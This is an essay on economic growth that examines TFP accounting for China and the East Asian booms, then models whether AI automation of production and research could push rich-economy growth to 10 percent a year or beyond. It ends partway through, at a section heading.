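The share due to TFP doubles if we also credit it with the investment it encourages. We do this as in the benchmark where capital grows as fast as output, by dividing TFP growth by labour's share of income, which is about one half in these estimates. TFP then accounts for 6.0 percentage points of growth a year, or four-fifths of the total. Zhu (2012) used this method and got 78 percent. Two economists could therefore agree on all the facts, yet one could attribute 40 percent of China's growth to productivity and the other 80 percent, because only the second credits TFP with this investment.

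In his more recent account, Zhu puts TFP growth above 4 percent a year from 1978 to 2007. CORE Econ's estimate of 1.3 percent is much lower partly because it also covers the years before China's market reforms and the slowdown after 2007. Zhu also used a standard growth model to work out how fast China would have grown between 1990 and 2007 under different conditions:

| Condition | Growth of total output per year |
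|---|---|
| What happened | 9.5% |
| Investment rate stays at its 1990 level | 8.5% |
| Investment rate and employment both stay at their 1990 levels | 7.9% |
| No TFP growth | 3.5% |

China invested an unusually large part of its output. Investment rose from about 30 percent of GDP in 1978 to 38 percent in 2007. Measured in 1978 prices, the rate fell from 30 to 15 percent by 1990 and then recovered to 25 percent. New America's *The Future of Chinese Growth* (2011) links the boom to three bursts of investment, each lasting five or six years. This is compatible with Zhu's result. Capital grew quickly because China kept investing a large share of its fast-growing output, and without rising productivity that investment would have run into diminishing returns.

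Some of the productivity growth came from people leaving farms. Agriculture employed 75 percent of Chinese workers in 1978 and 26 percent in 2019. Brandt and colleagues estimate that output per worker grew by 7.4 percent a year between 1980 and 2019, of which 1.5 percentage points came from workers moving into more productive sectors. Even their 1.5 points may be too high, because they assume that each newcomer to a factory produces as much as the average worker already there.

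Most of the improvement happened within sectors. In 1978, villages began to let households farm their own plots instead of working collectively, and farm TFP grew by 5.6 percent a year until 1984. According to estimates that Zhu cites, lower barriers to trade among China's regions added about 2 points a year to productivity growth between 2000 and 2005, easier migration added 1.1 points, and freer foreign trade added less than one. Chinese firms also learned from foreign ones. Between 1991 and 2016, most technological change in China consisted of improving products that richer countries had created, whereas in the United States it consisted mostly of creating new ones.

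The official figures may exaggerate China's growth. The Penn World Table, a database for comparing economies across countries, lowers China's official growth by an average of 2.7 percentage points a year for 1953 to 2019. If the same correction applied to the boom years, growth of 10 percent would become a little over 7. Brandt, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *China's Economic Slowdown*, also call the national accounts "probably exaggerated". Estimates of TFP vary even more. A review of 150 studies found average TFP growth of about 2 percent a year after 1978, half of Zhu's figure.

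### Did the other Asian booms come from extra inputs?

In the early 1990s, many economists took the rapid growth of East Asia as a sign of rapid productivity growth. Young's detailed accounts for four economies suggested otherwise. His continuously compounded rates, in percent a year, are:

| Economy | Output | Capital | Labour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–1991 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
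| Singapore, 1966–1990 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea outside farming, 1966–1990 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan outside farming, 1966–1990 | 9.6 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 2.4 |

Output in these economies grew very fast, but TFP grew at rates Young also found in many other countries. The labour column adjusts hours for workers' education, age and sex, so it rises when better-educated workers replace less educated ones.

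Singapore is the extreme case. The share of its population in work rose from 27 to 51 percent, and the share of workers with at least some secondary education rose from 16 to 66 percent. Investment rose from 11 percent of GDP in 1960 to 47 percent in 1984. No country can keep making such changes for long. The share of people in work, for example, can't double again from 51 percent.

Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, checked these results using wages and the returns to capital, much as Clark did for medieval England. He found about the same TFP growth as Young did for South Korea and Hong Kong, but his estimates were 1 percentage point a year higher for Taiwan and more than 2 points higher for Singapore.

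In Young's figures for Singapore, capital grew 3 percentage points a year faster than output, and its owners received a constant share of income. Together these imply that the return on each unit of capital fell by about half in 24 years. Hsieh found that the return had not fallen at all. With a capital share of 0.53, using a constant return instead of one that falls 3 percent a year would add 1.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth, which is most of the gap between the two estimates.

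The two methods must give the same answer when the data are consistent, so some of the Singaporean figures must be wrong. Young had himself complained about them, noting, for example, that at least 40 percent of the output in the country's index of industrial production was not adjusted for price changes. But even on Hsieh's figures, Singapore's TFP grew by only about 2 percent a year, similar to Young's estimates for Hong Kong and Taiwan, so added capital and labour would still account for most of its growth. *East Asian Growth Before and After the Crisis* (Crafts 1999), a survey written before Hsieh's article, also stressed unusually fast accumulation and a favourable change in the age structure, and found TFP growth somewhat disappointing.

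### Why did the booms end?

Japan had much less left to copy by the end of its boom. In Maddison's estimates, its output per person rose from a fifth of the American level in 1950 to more than two-thirds in 1973. Growth in output per person fell from 9.0 percent a year in the 1960s to 3.4 percent after 1970.

That can't be the whole explanation for China, which slowed while it was still far behind the United States. Its output per person was one-fortieth of the American level in 1978 and still less than one-fifth in 2012. Yet its growth in total output fell from 13 percent in 2007 to 6 percent in 2019.

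Returns to investment fell sharply in the meantime. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Chinese government spent heavily on infrastructure and housing. Brandt and colleagues report that capital per unit of output almost doubled in infrastructure, rose by 56 percent in housing, and rose by about a quarter in the business sector. China already had most of the roads and railways it badly needed, so additional ones did less for growth.

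Workers also became scarcer. The number of children and old people per person of working age had fallen during the boom but began to rise in 2008, and total employment has fallen since 2015. Fewer farmers were left to move, although easier migration still added 1.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 2005 and 2015.

Zhu's simulations suggest that slower TFP growth mattered most. After 2007 it averaged only about 1 percent a year. If employment had stayed at its 2014 level and the investment rate had kept rising, output would have grown less than half a percentage point faster between 2007 and 2022. If TFP had grown by 3 percent a year, output would have grown 2.7 points faster.

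He blames a shift from local experiments towards central planning. One of his examples is the crane maker ZPMC, which learned to build cranes by taking apart foreign machines and by 2008 had 70 percent of the world market for port machinery. In 2009 it merged with a struggling state company, and the government encouraged it to enter offshore oil. It built four drilling platforms and found buyers for two.

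Evidence from individual firms only partly supports this explanation. Brandt, Dai and colleagues find that productivity in Chinese manufacturing, excluding technical change that only makes workers more productive, grew by 5.7 percent a year from 1998 to 2007 and shrank by 0.2 percent a year from 2010 to 2019. They calculate that if capital and workers had always gone to the firms best able to use them, growth would still have fallen, from 5.4 to 2.2 percent a year. Worse allocation therefore explains a little under half of the slowdown. The rest could reflect easy gains running out, but the policies Zhu criticises may also have discouraged firms from improving.

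### How quickly do fast growers fall back?

A country that grows very fast in one decade usually grows at a rate much closer to the average in the next. Pritchett and Summers call this regression to the mean the most robust fact about differences in growth between countries. Growth in one decade explains only 6 to 13 percent of the variation in growth between countries in the following decade. On average, about a third of a country's lead over the world's average growth rate remains in the next decade. If the average is 2 percent, a country that has been growing at 8 percent would be expected to grow at about 4 percent.

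Booms have persisted somewhat more than slumps. Countries growing faster than average kept 44 percent of their lead, which would raise the expected growth rate in this example to 4.6 percent.

The 28 episodes of growth above 6 percent had a median length of nine years, and the minimum for inclusion was eight. Of the 21 that had ended by 2010, all but South Korea's in 1982 and China's in 1991 were followed by slower growth. Median growth after the 21 episodes was 2.1 percent a year. Taiwan's boom lasted 32 years and South Korea's lasted 29, in two stages. China's had lasted 33 years and was still going when the data ended.

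The figure of 2.1 percent is slightly misleading, because an episode counts as over only once growth has changed substantially. It measures how far growth tends to fall when a boom ends, not when the boom will end. The comparisons between decades do not have this problem. Pritchett and Summers used them to predict that China's output per person would grow by 5.0 percent a year from 2013 to 2023, whereas extending the previous trend gave 9.7 percent. According to official figures, it grew by between 5 and 6 percent a year.

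The same pattern helps explain why growth in the richest countries looks predictable. Someone in 1910 who assumed that Danish output per person would keep growing by 1.9 percent a year would have forecast its 2010 level to within about 1 percent. Denmark was already growing at close to the average rate, so a return to the average would not have slowed it much.

Regression to the mean is good evidence against expecting one country to grow faster than all others for decades. It is weaker evidence against a technology speeding up growth everywhere, because the mean would then rise, as it did after the Industrial Revolution.

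### Growth figures that mislead

Some of the highest growth rates on record came from oil booms, which have little to do with how fast an economy can become more productive. Guyana began pumping oil from large offshore fields in December 2019, and its output rose by more than 60 percent in 2022. A country of under a million people can grow at that rate while new fields are opening, but the growth stops when production levels off. In Gabon, an earlier oil boom raised output per person by 9.3 percent a year from 1968 to 1976, after which output per person fell by 2.7 percent a year. Pritchett and Summers leave Equatorial Guinea out of their calculations because oil made its growth so unusual.

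Ireland's official statistics initially showed growth of 26 percent in 2015, because a few multinational companies had moved valuable assets, such as patents, to their Irish subsidiaries. Profits from goods made and sold elsewhere began to count as Irish output, although Irish factories and offices had not become a quarter more productive. The statistics office later introduced a measure of national income that removes most of this effect. Ireland had a real boom earlier, with growth per person of 6.4 percent a year from 1987 to 2002.

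Recoveries can be just as fast. American output grew by about 11 percent a year from 1933 to 1936, but that only brought it back to roughly its 1929 level. The factories and skills already existed, so people only had to start using them again. Countries emerging from war can grow quickly for the same reason, as Sierra Leone did after 1999.

The Second World War produced the fastest growth that a frontier economy has recorded. American output almost doubled between 1939 and 1944, growing by an average of about 14 percent a year. Much of this came from putting idle resources to work. Unemployment fell from about 15 percent in 1940 to about 1 percent in 1944, millions of women took jobs, and factories ran extra shifts. The government bought much of the additional output as ships, aircraft and ammunition, whose real value is hard to measure because they had no ordinary market price. When the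 orders stopped, output fell, dropping by more than a tenth in 1946.

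## What would have to be true for the richest economies to grow that fast?

Output per person in the richest economies could grow by 10 percent a year only if research expanded several times faster than it does now, or if machines did most human work at low cost. Higher saving would not be enough. If machines could do both production and research, growth in most standard growth models would pass 10 percent and keep rising.

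### More saving

An economy that saves more can build more machines, but the boost to growth fades. The economist Robert Solow explained why in a model he published in 1956. Each year people invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of the capital stock wears out, so

> growth of capital = s / (capital-output ratio) − d

The capital-output ratio is the capital stock divided by a year's output. Suppose it is 3, people save 21 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 21/3 − 5 = 2 percent a year. If output also grows by 2 percent, the ratio stays at 3 and growth can continue at that rate.

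If saving now doubles to 42 percent, capital growth jumps to 9 percent. With a capital share of 0.4, TFP growth of 1.2 percent and a constant workforce, output grows by (0.4 × 9) + 1.2 = 4.8 percent. But capital is now growing faster than output, so the ratio of capital to output rises and more of each year's investment goes on replacing worn-out machines. Output growth falls to 3.4 percent after ten years and 2.6 percent after 25, and eventually returns to 2 percent as the ratio approaches 6. Output ends up 59 percent higher than it would have been without the extra saving.

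The cause is diminishing returns to capital. In this example, even one year of 10 percent growth would require people to save 81 percent of output.

### Faster ideas

Better technology does not run into this limit, but it takes research to produce. In what economists call semi-endogenous growth models, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995,

> growth of technology = constant × research input / (level of technology)^β

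Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. To keep growth constant, research input has to grow β times as fast as technology, so in the long run

> growth of technology = growth of research input / β

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues estimated that β is about 3.1 for the whole economy. They found that the productivity of American research halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate. Erdil and Besiroglu use the inverse of β, 0.32, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), meaning that a 1 percent rise in research input eventually improves technology by 0.32 percent.

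TFP growth of 10 percent a year would therefore need research input to grow by 31 percent a year. In the earlier benchmark, 10 percent growth in output per worker needs TFP growth of only 6 percent, which would require research input to grow by about 19 percent a year. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast for long. The world has about 10 million of them, and at 19 percent a year they would outnumber today's world population in about 40 years.

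### Could AI supply the researchers?

Computing power is growing fast enough to support economic growth of 10 percent a year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) estimates that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The total capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, a growth rate of about 130 percent a year.

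But if machines took over only research, such growth could not last. An economy still limited by its supply of workers would have to build the chips, so research input would eventually grow only as fast as output. If β is 3 and the population grows at rate n, technology grows at n/3 with human researchers and n/2 with automated ones. With population growth of 0.5 percent, automating research would raise technology growth from 0.17 to 0.25 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek still expect a period of rapid progress first, because spending on computers and similar equipment is less than 2 percent of American GDP and could rise much further. During that period, researchers might also invent machines that could do the remaining work.

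β also varies widely between fields. Chip efficiency has improved about five times as fast as the number of chip researchers has grown. In AI software, the computing power needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year, which is also faster than the growth in researchers. If research in these fields needed only computing power, the results of automated research could speed up further research.

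Nobody knows whether these estimates would hold if research input grew several times faster than it has in the past. A million researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research group Epoch AI, suggests that ways of dividing up research have usually improved fast enough to keep up, but may not if automated researchers multiply very quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), on AI that improves AI, leaves measuring the returns to research outside steady growth to future work.

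The best direct evidence comes from AI companies. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that test scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR, allowing for wider uncertainty, puts the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version.

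The result surprised some specialists. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The apparent acceleration depends on including models that Anthropic has not released. With public models alone, one could argue there was a single jump and no lasting change in pace.

Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model say, on average, that it makes them about 12 times as productive. If they are right and their work is the only input, then a twelvefold increase in research effort has less than doubled the pace of progress. Either they overestimate the benefit, or something else, such as computing power for experiments, limits progress. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. In *The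 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's benchmark implied.

If METR is right, AI has increased effective research input in one field by far more than 31 percent in about a year. Extending this to the whole economy is a much bigger step, because an AI researcher can often test an idea by running a program, whereas someone developing a drug or a crop has to wait to see how patients respond or how plants grow.

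### Machines that replace workers

Solow's limit on growth from saving would disappear if new machines no longer needed people to run them. This depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The economy can keep growing just by adding capital if the elasticity is above 1, but the scarcer input holds back output if it is below 1. Trammell and Korinek put the elasticity at no more than 1 today.

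In the extreme case, machines can do everything workers do, and output becomes proportional to capital. The formula for growth is then the same as before, except that the capital-output ratio no longer rises as capital accumulates:

> growth of output = s / (capital-output ratio) − d

With a ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5 percent, growth of 10 percent requires saving of (10 + 5) × 3 = 45 percent of output. If machines become cheaper or more productive, the economy needs less capital for each unit of output:

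| Capital-output ratio | Growth when people save 21% | Saving needed for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 45% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 16% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 7.5% |

In the first row, production is fully automated, but the economy grows by only 2 percent a year. Full automation leads to fast growth only if the machines are cheap relative to what they produce and last long enough. If a quarter of the capital wore out or became obsolete each year, as might happen in an economy that relied heavily on computer chips, 10 percent growth would require saving 35 percent of output, even with a ratio of capital to annual output of 1.

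Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar calculation for AI workers used alongside ordinary capital. They estimate that the chips and electricity needed to match one human worker cost about 15,000 dollars, assuming that the brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations per second and that software can match its efficiency. With no improvement in technology and a saving rate of about 20 percent, output would then grow by 30 percent a year before depreciation. By the same formula, output would grow by 10 percent a year, after subtracting 5 percent for depreciation, if each AI worker cost about 40,000 dollars.

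But if the brain performs ten times as many calculations, which is also plausible, each AI worker would cost 150,000 dollars and growth would be only about 1 percent. Chip prices for a given performance were halving about every two and a half years when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, so a tenfold difference in cost would take about eight years to disappear. Their figure also leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot cost around 100,000 dollars.

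Once it is possible to build machines that can do all work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, even without a sudden fall in their price. If the machines cost ten times as much as human workers and wages grew by 2 percent a year, that would take 116 years. In Hanson's model of machine intelligence, full automation comes sooner because computer prices keep falling.

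Machines so far show little sign of becoming general substitutes for workers. Trammell and Korinek find that in American data up to 2025, growth has not accelerated, computers' share of capital has not risen rapidly, and capital's share of income has risen only modestly.

### Automating production and research together

When machines do research as well as produce goods and services, better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more machines, and some of those machines improve the technology further.

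Let α be the percentage by which output rises when capital increases by 1 percent. It is about 0.4 today and would rise towards 1 as machines took over production. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 / (1 − α) percent once capital has caught up. If a fixed share of output pays for automated research, research input rises by the same percentage. With β at 3.1, this leads to a further improvement in technology of

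> 0.32 / (1 − α) percent

At today's α of 0.4, the result is 0.53 percent, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. At 0.8 it is 1.6 percent, so each round is larger and growth accelerates. The threshold is an α of 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same threshold for an economy in which AI can already replace workers. They conclude that growth would accelerate in such an economy even if doubling the machines, with technology unchanged, less than doubled output.

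But some parts of the economy are harder to automate than others, and progress in one field can help another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to a network of research fields. Growth accelerates if two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one loop, progress in one field aids another, as when better software helps engineers design chips, and in the other, higher economic output pays for more research.

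Links between fields can sustain an acceleration that neither field could sustain alone. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further 0.6 percent improvement in software and 0.5 percent in chips, and a 1 percent improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6 percent in chips and 0.5 percent in software. In either field alone, each round of gains would be only 0.6 times the size of the last. But if both fields improve by 1 percent, both then improve by another 1.1 percent, and the gains grow with each round.

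In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere. The equations reach infinite output within six years. Tasks that AI can't do slow this down but don't prevent it if automation advances quickly enough. The simulation is deliberately simple and starts from full automation of software research, so the six years should not be taken as a forecast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, including economic feedback, as a question for future work.

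### What broader studies found

In a 2021 study, Davidson looked at many growth models, including ones economists had designed to explain steady growth. When he changed them so that capital could replace labour very effectively, they typically predicted growth above 30 percent a year. In his account, growth settled near 2 percent because the number of researchers kept rising while ideas got harder to find, and the two effects roughly balanced. AI could restore Kremer's loop between output and ideas, with machines in place of people. If it doesn't, slower population growth could reduce growth in the number of researchers, so he also considers stagnation plausible.

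Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to this argument and found none decisive, though they took those about regulation and scarce inputs seriously. They gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

A less demanding possibility is that automation raises output once without changing its long-run growth rate. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of tasks almost for free, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output could then rise a hundredfold as people moved into the remaining tasks. Spread over 48 years, that would be growth of 10 percent a year. The hundredfold figure is an upper limit because it assumes unlimited machine work on every automated task.

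*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, combines these mechanisms. It links spending on AI to computing power, computing power to the share of tasks AI can do, and that share to output, part of which people reinvest in AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in world product can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. They then added three obstacles: AI companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how much work AI can take over, and displaced workers who never find new jobs. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

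These growth rates apply to one stage of a transition, and the economy could not sustain them without further automation. With an elasticity of about 0.6, as in GATE, the formula behind the hundredfold figure implies that free machine work on 30 percent of tasks would multiply total work by at most about 2.5. Growth of 20 percent a year would reach that limit in five years.

GATE's default settings also imply that the world should have invested 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output, and that growth in 2027 will be 23 percent. Potlogea and Ho call that growth forecast extremely unlikely and do not know exactly why the model's investment figure is so much higher than real investment. The model leaves out some things that would raise growth, such as improvements in technology outside AI, but also the difficulty of building robots and the time businesses need to adopt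 new technology. It is useful for showing that fast growth might not require full automation, but much less useful for predicting when that growth might begin.

### Why steady growth of 10 percent is a narrow outcome

In the model where machines do research and part of production, growth either settles at a fairly low rate or accelerates without limit. Below the dividing line of 0.68, total output eventually grows at

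> population growth × (1 − α) / (0.68 − α)

With population growth of 0.5 percent a year, growth in output per person is:

| α | Lasting growth of output per person |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.6% |
| 0.60 | 2.0% |
| 0.65 | 5.3% |
| 0.66 | 8.0% |
| 0.67 | 16.0% |
| above 0.68 | keeps accelerating |

For growth to settle between 8 and 12 percent a year, α would have to lie between 0.660 and 0.667. Nothing in the model pushes α into that range, and if automation continued, α would soon pass through it.

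Growth could still stay near 10 percent for about two decades as it accelerates, without any exact coincidence, provided that machines transform production much more than research. Suppose machines do all the production but research remains slow, so that output per unit of capital rises by 1.2 percent a year. Growth would then take about 24 years to rise from 8 to 12 percent. If output per unit of capital rose by 5 percent a year, the same rise would take eight years.

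A scarce resource could also keep growth steady. If land and other natural resources have a fixed weight in production and machines do everything else, growth eventually settles at TFP growth divided by that weight. This is the growth accounting identity's benchmark with land in place of labour. With TFP growth of 1.2 percent, a weight of 12 percent would give growth of 10 percent, and a weight of 5 percent would give 24 percent. Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5 percent. The result also requires TFP growth to stay constant, which is unlikely once machines do the research.

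### Do the predictions rest on exact numbers?

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that explosive growth is a trivial result of models that are extremely sensitive to their assumptions. If technology is fixed, growth is steady only when α is exactly 1, a requirement economists call a knife-edge condition. If α is slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, output reaches infinity.

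The criticism is correct about the very long run, but it matters much less over a few decades. Suppose α is 0.95, technology never improves, people save 21 percent of output, and the capital-output ratio starts at 1. Growth begins at about 15 percent and has fallen only to about 9 percent by the time output is 700 times larger. It eventually approaches zero, but a forecaster looking at this century would hardly notice the difference from an α of 1.

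When research is automated too, any α above 0.68 makes growth accelerate, and it is now steady growth that requires an exact value. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that even this depends on the kind of equation economists choose. In the usual equation, growth that is faster than exponential always takes output to infinity at a finite date. In a slightly different one, growth can keep accelerating forever without doing so. He also shows that output can reach infinity only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. A company that needs two years to build a chip factory can't go through infinitely many rounds in a decade, although each round could still bring a larger gain than the last.

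The think tank's more serious objection is to the figure of 0.32, which it expects to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply. Bloom and colleagues measured it in an economy where the number of human researchers grew by a few percent a year. If the figure fell to 0.1, growth would accelerate only with α above 0.9, so machines would have to take over nearly all of production as well.

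## What could keep growth lower, or bring it to an end?

Essential work that machines can't do could keep growth in the richest economies well below 10 percent a year. So could the time that businesses and governments need to adopt what machines can do. Both obstacles could shrink. Physical limits are firmer, but energy use growing at 10 percent a year would take about a century to reach them.

### Spending moves to whatever stays scarce

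The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) puts manufacturing, law and banking at roughly 20 percent of the American and British economies, and argues that even if AI doubled productivity there, total output would rise by only 20 percent. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes people would buy twice as many goods and twice as much legal advice. They would more likely buy somewhat more and spend the savings on other things.

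How much more people buy depends on the elasticity of substitution between these products and everything else. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling these sectors' productivity would reduce their share of spending from 20 to 15 percent and raise total output by 13 percent. Doubling it again would add another 9 percent. Even if these sectors no longer needed any workers, total output would be only 56 percent higher than at the start.

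Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of televisions, which have become cheap while health care and child care take up more of household budgets.

The same thing happens among the tasks that go into producing something. Suppose production needs many equally important tasks, and machines start doing a share m of them for nothing. Workers who used to do those tasks move to the others. With an elasticity of σ between tasks, a simple case of the model by Jones and Tonetti gives

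> increase in output = (1 / (1 − m))^(σ / (1 − σ)) × 1 / (1 − m) = (1 / (1 − m))^(1 / (1 − σ))

The first factor is the gain from having as much as anyone wants of the free tasks. The second is the gain from having more workers on each remaining task. When σ is 0.5, the two factors are equal, and output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − m)². Making half of all tasks free therefore quadruples output. Over 15 years, that is growth of 9.7 percent a year. Growth then stops unless machines take over more tasks or people get better at the ones they still do.

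The answer is very sensitive to the elasticity:

| Elasticity between tasks | Output when half of tasks are free | Growth per year over 15 years | Output when 90% of tasks are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2 times | 4.7% | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 6.8% | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9.7% | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 16 times | 20.3% | 10,000 times |

At an elasticity of 1 there is no upper limit, because people could make up for any scarce task by using more of the free ones.

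### How strong are the weak links?

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower, because the capital-labour estimates also reflect firms handing whole tasks over to machines.

They also note that computers' share of income in American private business rose to about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

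Because the elasticity is so low, even unlimited AI adds surprisingly little at first. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, and making all of it free would raise output by less than 1 percent. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output would rise by nearly a fifth if AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, and nothing else changed. But the displaced workers would presumably move to other work. If they doubled the workforce in the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the existing workers, the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent.

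Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If that share had stayed at its 1950 level, 87 percent of TFP growth since then would not have happened. They got the shares by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a method they call heroic, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

If these figures are taken at face value, though, the formula above with an elasticity of 0.3 implies that the change from 33 to 81 percent corresponds to growth of about 2.5 percent a year, close to the historical rate. For growth of 10 percent, the share of tasks left to people would have to fall about four times as fast, from 19 percent to 7 percent in 15 years and to under 3 percent in 30.

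In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If machines everywhere instead improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 in the March 2026 version of the paper, and reaches 13 percent in the update that Jones presented in May in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In this scenario, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some tasks.

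The fast simulation starts with growth of more than 4 percent a year, which hasn't happened. Forecasters expect American output to grow by 2.6 percent in 2026, according to *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* in The Business Times.

Long-run growth also depends heavily on whether machines can do the last few percent of tasks. If they can never do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, but if they can do everything, growth explodes. In the slow simulation, the two paths look the same for 75 years, so growth statistics from that period could not show which one the economy was on.

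Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the wider disagreement about AI and growth to these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Once people are no longer the weak links, the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering, and energy and other physical inputs would limit growth instead.

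The blog makes a fair point about the data, which end between 2017 and 2023 and so can't show much effect from recent AI. But its date for robots depends on extrapolating from progress on cognitive tests to physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still be doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Dexterity is the main difficulty only in the rewiring.

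A low elasticity doesn't rule out 10 percent growth. If machines did 95 percent of tasks at no cost and the elasticity were 0.3, output could rise 72-fold, enough for 45 years of 10 percent growth. Whether growth gets that high depends on how fast machines take over those tasks.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth soon

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for growth to reach double digits in the next 10 to 15 years:

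1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

If each of the five had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five held would be 17 percent. But they are not independent. Capable robots, for instance, would both speed up automation and lower the price of many services that would otherwise absorb people's spending. Moll and Imas also make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their argument is compatible with very fast growth later.

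### Can automation spread through the whole economy in 15 years?

Syverson thinks AI is plausibly the newest general purpose technology, one with uses in all sorts of production, like electricity or the computer. Earlier ones raised productivity growth, but slowly. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after several vehicles finished a long desert race without a driver in 2005.

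Cost explains part of the delay. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the spread of computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. Training the software for a firm's own purposes costs the same whether it then checks a thousand items or a million, so large firms adopt first. In the model, only 23 percent of American firms automate this way by 2035, but those firms employ 60 percent of workers, so adoption is much faster when measured by jobs.

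The BIS, an international organisation of central banks, finds that less educated people and older people still make little use of AI. It adds that regulation and disruption to supply networks may prevent gains in individual firms from adding up to equal gains for the economy.

The best reply is that AI needs much less new equipment than electricity did. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its release in November 2022, because people already had computers and internet connections. A capable AI agent might also fit into a business much as a new remote employee does, learning its existing systems without waiting for managers to redesign them. Moll and Imas reject comparing AI to a sudden supply of new workers. Fast early use is also only weak evidence that organisations will change quickly, because trying a chatbot is easier for a hospital than changing how it admits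 patients.

Physical work seems harder to automate, since somebody has to build the robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI able to do all cognitive work could also design the machines for physical work, and that building them would be relatively straightforward. Using official tables of what each American industry buys from the others, it estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year. But this estimate is for an economy that is already fully automated. It is much less useful for judging how long the first large generation of robots would take to build, and Moll and Imas's argument is about those 15 years.

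Regulation could slow growth further, even where the machines work. If the law requires a doctor to approve each prescription or an inspector to visit each building site, the supply of doctors and inspectors will limit output. Governments could relax such rules, and would have a strong reason to if they saw a rival country growing by 10 percent a year. They might do so quickly for factories but much more reluctantly for medicine or schools, where voters care about safety and about who provides the care or teaching.

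### Would people keep buying what machines make?

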